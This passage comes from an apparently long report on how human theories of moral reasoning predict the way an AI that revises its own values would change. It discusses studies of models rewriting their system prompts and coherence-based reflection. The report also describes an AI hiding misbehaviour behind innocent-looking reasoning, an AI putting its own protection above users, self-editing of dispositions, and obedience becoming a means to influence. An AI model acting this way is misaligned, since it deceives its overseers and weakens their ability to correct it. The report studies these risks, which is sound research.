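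Swapping two options within a question is different from the human order experiments, in which people judge one case and then another. No published study seems to have given language models Switch and Footbridge one after the other in the same conversation, in both orders. The closest is a check in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of medical decisions. Its main experiments put several scenarios to a model in one session, so a question about a smoker might influence the answer to a later one about a drinker. Rerunning 19 model configurations with each question in a fresh session did not change the main patterns. This is only weak evidence that earlier questions had little influence, because the check did not reverse the order of the cases and it concerned averages, which could hide opposite shifts.

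The missing experiment would be easier to run on models than on people. A person who has judged Footbridge cannot forget it, but a model can judge the cases in one order and then, in a new conversation with no memory of the first, in the other. The experimenter could then ask for a general principle and, at the end, for all the verdicts again. This would show whether models, like Nadia and Owen, reach different principles from the same starting point, and whether reasoning makes that more or less likely.

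### Similar results, different causes

A language model learns from text in which people defend their verdicts, appeal to principles and sometimes change their minds. It could reproduce the pattern Haidt describes by imitating human explanations, however it reached its own verdict. The results with reasoning off and on also do not show that a model has two systems of the kind Greene proposed, because the same network produces both the quick answer and the reasoning. Each extra token, even a dot, gives the network more computation before it answers.

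Models also differ from people in ways that a shared mechanism would have to explain. Yuan and colleagues point out that people tend to become less honest when given time to deliberate, while the models became more honest. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered dilemmas in ways that make people more willing to break a moral rule. They spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described a victim's suffering vividly, or made the victim a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models also became more likely to break the rule. But spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, while the 132 people surveyed responded most to family ties and then to suffering. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. Switching reasoning on made only a marginal difference.

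Examining a model's internal activity can give more direct evidence. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from that activity. When a dilemma set two moral concerns against each other, the activity partly combined the patterns for each concern, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The paper concludes that the model represents the conflict and has not already resolved it. This resembles Białek and De Neys's evidence that people sense the conflict in a dilemma before they deliberate. However, a probe can only show that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

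To establish a cause, researchers have to change a model's internal activity and see whether its verdict changes. Sauter and Schirmer made a model more or less sensitive to context by shifting its activity in one direction or the other. This is stronger evidence about the model than any resemblance between its answers and ours, but it doesn't show whether anything similar happens in people.

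## What each account predicts for an AI that revises its values

Suppose a language model examined its values, and its conclusions lasted because it wrote them into its own instructions or its developer trained it on them. Haidt, Greene and the rationalists developed their accounts for people, but each account implies a prediction about what the model would end up valuing.

### Three forecasts for one habit

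Askell and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned always to recommend professional help. Such a model might suggest a therapist to a user who cannot sleep after a quarrel with her sister and wants to know what to say to her. Suppose somebody then asks the model whether it recommends professional help too often, and its conclusion will carry over into later conversations.

If reasoning mostly justifies verdicts, the model will defend its habit of suggesting therapists. Its stated reason may change from being unqualified to respecting expertise, but it will keep suggesting them. Other people's reactions could still change the habit, for instance if raters began to score such answers lower.

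If deliberation overrides intuition, the model acts on its explicit goal of helping the user, despite its trained aversion to giving personal advice, once it reflects and works out that she needs help wording an apology. The aversion remains, however, and may affect the model's behavior again whenever it answers quickly.

If consistency reasoning governs how the model revises its values, the model will compare cases. It helps people write to their landlords without sending them to a lawyer, so it needs a relevant difference between a landlord and a sister to justify treating the two cases differently. If it finds none, it can become more consistent either by starting to help with quarrels or by starting to send people to lawyers. It might also generalize from the habit and put its own protection first, as Askell and colleagues fear.

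The table extends these forecasts to the five questions from the beginning of the report.

| Question | Reasoning mostly justifies | Deliberation overrides | Consistency reasoning governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do verdicts move? | Little in private, more under the influence of others | Far where a trained aversion conflicts with an explicit goal | Far where the model finds verdicts it cannot reconcile |
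| In which direction? | Toward the views of users, raters and other models | Toward whatever serves the explicit goal | Toward fewer and broader principles, whose content may vary |
| Does the endpoint depend on the path? | Yes, on whom the model deals with | Less, since the same goal and facts give the same answer | Yes, if early verdicts harden into principles |
| Does learning a value's origin weaken it? | Hardly, though the model may defend it differently | It weakens aversions trained on cases unlike the present one | Yes, if the origin gives a reason for doubt |
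| Does a changed principle change conduct? | Rarely, without practice or retraining | While the model deliberates | Usually |

The predictions about overriding come from Greene's original theory, because his revised theory does not predict which response further thought would favor. The explicit goal need not be utilitarian; in Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, it was to obey a written rule.

### Ngo: values become simpler

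In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo develops a version of the consistency forecast. Ngo describes an agent learning to treat its old values as examples of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values it already has, as a physicist has to balance simplicity against fit with the data.

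The danger depends on what the broader value turns out to be. A model that likes forming emotional connections and appearing trustworthy might come to see both as ways of gaining influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might settle on doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Either model's behavior might hardly change at first, because it would still have reason to be obedient and kind in familiar situations. But it would now treat obedience and kindness as means to something else, and could abandon them when they no longer served that purpose.

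Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about welfare. Ngo grants that utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, and the experiments suggest that such people are unusual. Horne and colleagues' participants kept their verdict on Transplant and thought less of the simple principle. Most people who accept the sacrifice in Footbridge do not think it is required.

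Ngo also thinks many Westerners have come to care about moral concerns other than harm mainly as ways of preventing harm, and therefore condemn harmless but taboo acts, such as consensual cannibalism, less often than other people do. The dumbfounding surveys partly fit this, since most participants who had no objection about harm or norms saw nothing wrong with Julie and Mark's behavior. But those surveys compared different people at one time, so they can't distinguish someone raised to care only about harm from someone who reached that view by reflection.

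Ngo expects AIs to systematize their values less than people do. Human brains are smaller than artificial networks could be and learn from less data, so people need simple values more. Even people rarely try to systematize anything except morality. Few, for example, look for a principle behind their taste in food. Training can also make values narrower. If a model values acquiring resources and is then trained only on tasks where the available resource is money, it may end up valuing only money.

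Current models may not have much of a system of values. Ajayi and colleagues conclude from their tests that models are still some way from having fully coherent preferences. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* argues that researchers can already begin to measure how models reflect on their values, though it does not treat drifting values as a real problem in current models.

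### Yudkowsky and Soares: an AI revises by its own lights

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect reflection to make matters worse. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an agent can revise its preferences only by using the ones it already has.

An AI that makes bad predictions has a reason to improve them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall has no such reason to drop that wish. When it reflects on the wish, it sees that keeping it leads to more giant cheesecakes, which it wants. It could therefore reach a reflective equilibrium that people find absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect small initial differences to compound, because each revision changes the standard the agent uses to make the next one.

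Their main evidence from humans is evolution. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, but people who learn this do not try to have as many descendants as possible. They judge their desires by what they already care about, such as loving a few children. This is good evidence that understanding a designer's purpose is not enough to make anyone adopt it. It is weaker evidence about how far an AI's values will differ from the intended ones, because developers can train models on descriptions of the values they want, and natural selection had no comparable way to shape people.

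Yudkowsky and Soares also know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had at about age six, and who doubt it would have had the same effect a few days later. But people are poor judges of what shaped their opinions, as the experiment with electric shocks showed, and we can't test these accounts by repeating someone's childhood. The order experiments are a better test because they change the path and little else. They give the idea of compounding limited support, since the shifts in verdicts were modest and the effect on philosophers' principles did not reappear in the second study.

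A third example, slavery, counts partly against Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. They point out that people have gone from indifference about slavery to caring about the enslaved, and that stories and films have permanently changed people's principles. They take this to show that people revise their values in messy ways that are hard to predict. But it also shows that an agent's current preferences can include a readiness to be moved by arguments or by other people's suffering. So we can predict little from the claim that an AI will revise its values according to its current preferences until we know what those preferences are, including its preferences about changing its values.

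### Would reflection repair flawed goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the view that an intelligent AI would correct itself by understanding what its makers had wanted, noticing conflicts among its goals and working to fix them. The cheesecake example seems to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee this, because an AI can understand what its makers wanted without wanting it.

A more modest version is still defensible, in which an AI whose values are already mostly good uses them to correct the rest. The model that keeps suggesting therapists presumably also has the value of helping users feel better, which gives it a reason of its own to drop the habit. This is close to what Askell and colleagues hope for, though they also want human oversight in case it fails.

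The usual human evidence for this view is moral progress. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the example that people recognized slavery as wrong because it was inconsistent with principles of innate human rights. The British abolitionists did argue this way, but Jefferson found ways around the argument, and Clarkson and Wilberforce needed years to refute the slavers' excuses. People seem to fix an inconsistency mainly when somebody keeps pointing it out and they have no excuses left.

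For reflection to improve an agent's values, the better value also has to be the stronger one. Phelps-Roper's love for her mother probably decided which verdict she gave up, and in the encyclopedia's far-right example, the attraction to equality was too weak to survive reflection. An AI with a strong concern for its own protection and a weak concern for its users could make itself more consistent by caring even less about its users.

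### Six models rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models revise their own system prompts, which shape their behavior. Each model started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it or announced that it was finished. Stroganov tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 under three kinds of instruction: to do whatever they liked, to make themselves happier, or to make themselves better. Each combination of model and instruction had three runs, for a total of 54, and most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

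Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model. They were in the first version the models wrote and were still common in the last. No model wrote down a value oriented toward deception, manipulation, power or harm. Five of the models could also be asked about their values directly, without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers.

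The models differed much more in when they stopped.

| Model | Runs in which it stopped by choice, out of 9 | Average number of versions | Share of drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 4% |

The instructions also affected whether models stopped. They stopped in 15 of the 18 runs without an assigned goal, but in only 7 of the 18 in which they had to improve themselves. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still had not stopped.

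That run looks a lot like reasoning that only justifies. GPT-4o described version 50 as a "remarkable evolution", though it had mostly replaced adjectives, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". To test whether such changes made a difference, Stroganov had models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement, then asked the same model which answer was better without saying which prompt had produced it. Stroganov counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer when the order was swapped. GPT-4o showed no such preference in any of its 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt 8 times and the one from the newer prompt 3 times, with 7 undecided.

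One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the consistency forecast some support. Told to make itself happier, the model cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It explained that instructions about how to follow values were unnecessary if the values were there. This resembles systematization, but other models did the opposite. Grok-4 kept adding items such as "health literacy" to a list, and GPT-5.1 wrote itself up to 2,800 words of permissions to feel content. In one run, Gemini-3 Pro invented a series of personas, each of which criticized the one before. The Gardener replaced the Weaver because a tapestry does not grow, but the Weaver came back a few versions later. If reflection can lead back to a rejected position, it may never reach an equilibrium.

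The persistence of honesty and curiosity is weaker evidence than it seems. Stroganov measured which values appeared in the prompts, not whether the models acted honestly. Even in the prompts, 22 of the 54 runs dropped a common value, such as honesty or safety, at some point. And no one gave the models a reason to doubt honesty. Developers train models to describe good assistants in these terms, so the models would probably write the same things without reflecting.

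An experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) bears on whether small differences compound. Coding agents worked under different written values, which they could rewrite as they worked in one version of the experiment. With fixed values, agents given openness scored highest on a programming benchmark and those given conservation scored lowest. When the agents could rewrite their values, the gap between the best and worst of the six conditions was a third as large, so these differences shrank instead of compounding. But the paper compared scores, and agents with different values can score the same. Every agent also had the same measure of success, which an AI reflecting on its values in general would not have.

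### Reflection as a search for coherence

Qiu and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how a model can improve by thinking when nobody supplies new answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model would give all of them together:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + …

The closer the total is to zero, the better the answers predict one another. Qiu and colleagues connect this to reflective equilibrium. Suppose two models assign these invented probabilities to verdicts on the trolley cases Loop and Trapdoor.

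| Verdicts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Permit both | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Permit only Loop | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Permit only Trapdoor | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Forbid both | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Asked about each case separately, both models favor permitting Loop and forbidding Trapdoor. The first model permits Loop with probability 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and forbids Trapdoor with probability 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65. But that pair of verdicts has a coherence of log₂ 0.25 = −2, and the first model does better by forbidding both, since log₂ 0.40 is about −1.3. The second model does best by permitting both, so the two models reach opposite principles after reflecting, even though they gave the same answers before.

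The order of the cases does not affect the result. The first model's probability of forbidding both is 0.45 × 0.89 if it starts with Loop and 0.65 × 0.62 if it starts with Trapdoor, and both come to about 0.40. A perfect search for coherence would therefore avoid the order effects that divided Nadia and Owen, but a slightly different starting point would still affect it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real language models only approximately meet the condition about order.

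Coherent answers are easy to describe briefly, and preferring them can keep a learner from fitting accidents in its data. In their main theorem, Qiu and colleagues show that the best guarantee of accuracy in bad cases comes from using the model closest to the process that produced the true answers to measure coherence, which in practice means a pretrained model. They note that this result concerns a lower bound and does not show that the method beats its rivals in practice.

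They tested the method by having a small model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but each run's best round averaged 46%, so the model lost some of its gains by continuing to revise. A model sometimes settled on answers that were coherent but bad, and the team recommends stopping early. Reflection in general could have the same problem.

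None of this shows that coherent values are good ones. Mathematics has correct answers, and a pretrained model has seen many of them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants good values should use a model that already has them to measure coherence. The search would then extend those values to new cases, but it could not show whether they were right. They also warn that if a model's good behavior depends on a bias that training added, a small error in that bias could cause an arbitrarily large failure once the search exploits it.

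In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied a closely related method to moral questions. They took four models straight from pretraining and had each label moral claims as true or false so that the labels predicted and did not contradict one another. The models were given no human labels, but on everyday claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, they matched the crowd's judgment at least 81% of the time. The method also made the models more consistent about human rights, cutting their average error rate from 12% to 4% across thousands of statements about the rights of different groups.

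This is probably the best evidence that a search for coherence can repair a flaw, since checking for consistency can expose a model that affirms a right for one group and denies it to another. But the answers counted as correct were the ones most people give, and one of the two sources of moral claims excluded ambiguous items, so the results do not show where coherence would lead on questions that divide people. The models did worst on items labeled utilitarian, where two of them reached only 60%. These items involved judging which of two experiences was more pleasant, such as playing with a brother who giggles or with one who then takes a nap, so the low scores do not mean that coherence leads away from utilitarianism.

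### How an AI's situation differs from a person's

Ruth, the nurse in the earlier example, lost a tenth of her remaining dread each time she spoke up, but a model with fixed weights keeps its full aversion no matter how often it acts against it. This strengthens the forecast that trained dispositions persist and fits the forecast that deliberation overrides them only while it lasts. It weakens the consistency forecast, since a model that resolves a conflict today will face the same conflict in its next conversation. All of this could reverse if a developer trains the model on its own conclusions. Ngo expects that training might build a model's thoughts about how to trade off its goals into its weights. A single argument could then change a disposition that a person would need months of practice to lose.

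Training can also reward the reasons a model gives. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model learned to write innocent reasoning while it went on misbehaving, as a social intuitionist would expect. But rewarding reasons could also lead a model to believe them, because models can come to believe what they practice saying. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned to speak as an ordinary person talking to a counselor, with reactions that implied a belief such as "I am worthless." The models then expressed that belief on a questionnaire, even in their normal role as assistants. Their behavior changed too. In four of the groups tested, models trained to believe they were worthless were 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy.

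These were beliefs about the self, and nobody knows whether moral reasons work in the same way. If they do, that would count against the social intuitionist forecast, which assumes that justifications can change while the disposition stays the same. A reader commenting on *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* suspects that the reasons people state can change their dispositions too. Someone who often says she dislikes the suffering of other beings might eventually start to feel bad for shrimp.

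An AI might also be able to edit its own dispositions. People can do this only indirectly, such as by choosing their friends or practicing a new response, so an old feeling often survives a change of mind. An AI with the right access could remove the disposition directly. This strengthens the forecasts in which explicit goals or general principles win, and makes Yudkowsky and Soares's worry more serious. They imagine an AI that regards its curiosity as a crude substitute for calculating which information is worth having, and deletes it. If Railton is right that intuitions carry information, deleting one might remove information the AI still needs.

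An AI that revises its values might also change more than it meant to. Arora, Schluter and colleagues point out in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that instilling one value can alter behavior related to another, and that some values can make a model more sycophantic or addictive. Stroganov's models would have been bad at catching such side effects. None of the 631 notes about their attempts to improve themselves mentioned that an apparent difference between two versions might be due to chance. A faulty edit could move such a model's values in a direction that none of the three accounts predicts.

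The last difference concerns other people, who do most of the correcting in Haidt's model and in Mercier and Sperber's. An AI talks to far more people than any person does, but an ordinary user's influence usually ends with the conversation. Raters and developers have lasting influence because they decide what further training rewards. Haidt predicts that people's values drift toward those of their friends and allies. Applied to an AI, his model predicts drift toward whatever raters approve of, and this drift could be stronger than any that friends can cause.

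Models can also argue with one another. Mercier and Sperber's case for discussion depends on the participants disagreeing, but two copies of one model share their views and probably their blind spots. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between copies, in which each side keeps adjusting its argument to the other's, is a search for coherence like the one above. It can draw out what the model already knows, but it adds no outside evidence. Such debates would therefore make a model more consistent without making it much less dependent on its starting views. Debate with a different model or with people would correct those views better.

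### What could an AI conclude from knowing its origins?

An AI can read about its training, whereas a person who wonders where her values came from has to guess. The AI may conclude that it values honesty only because a company rewarded honest answers. As in any debunking argument, whether this should weaken the value depends on whether the training tracked the truth.

Natural selection had no aim of producing true moral beliefs, but developers at least try to choose good values, so learning that they instilled a value is more like learning that it came from one's parents. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 that a certain value is good, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to developers instilling it if it is good and 0.3 if it is not. Learning that they instilled it raises the odds that it is good from even to 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. If the value were instead a side effect of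 training, equally likely to arise whether or not it was good, the credence would stay at 0.5.

The second possibility is realistic. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed the open model Olmo-3 through the later stages of its training and found that its values changed in ways its developers may not have intended. For instance, the model became less safe after a stage meant to teach it which of two answers people prefer. The model that keeps recommending therapists could likewise discover that nobody wanted the habit to go so far. It should then distrust the habit more than its honesty. But it may be hard to tell which values are side effects, since researchers do not yet understand how particular training data changes a model's values.

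A model could also confuse whether it values honesty with whether honesty is worth valuing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that language models have no minds, including the argument that training on human text fully explains why they report experiences. A similar argument about values would be that a model says it values honesty only because training taught it to say so. If that is right, the statement is poor evidence that the model values honesty, but it does not follow that honesty is not worth valuing. The model could settle whether it values honesty by looking at how it behaves when lying would benefit it, but this would not show whether honesty is worth valuing.

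Rini's regress is harder for an AI to escape than for a person, because training gave the AI whatever standard it uses to judge its training. But the AI can compare two stages of that training. Pretraining exposes it to moral views from thousands of writers who disagree with one another, while its developer's later training comes from a much smaller group with its own interests. If the two conflict, the AI has a reason to look more closely.

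Even a successful debunking would not establish what the model should value next. If the model believes in moral facts, it should suspend judgment about a value whose origin it distrusts, but this gives it no reason to adopt the value its developer intended. If it regards its values as just what it cares about, like the second father in the earlier example, learning their origin need not trouble it. The cheesecake-loving AI could keep making cheesecake even after reading a complete account of the training error behind this value. A model that also cared about doing what its developers had meant would learn from the same account exactly what to fix.
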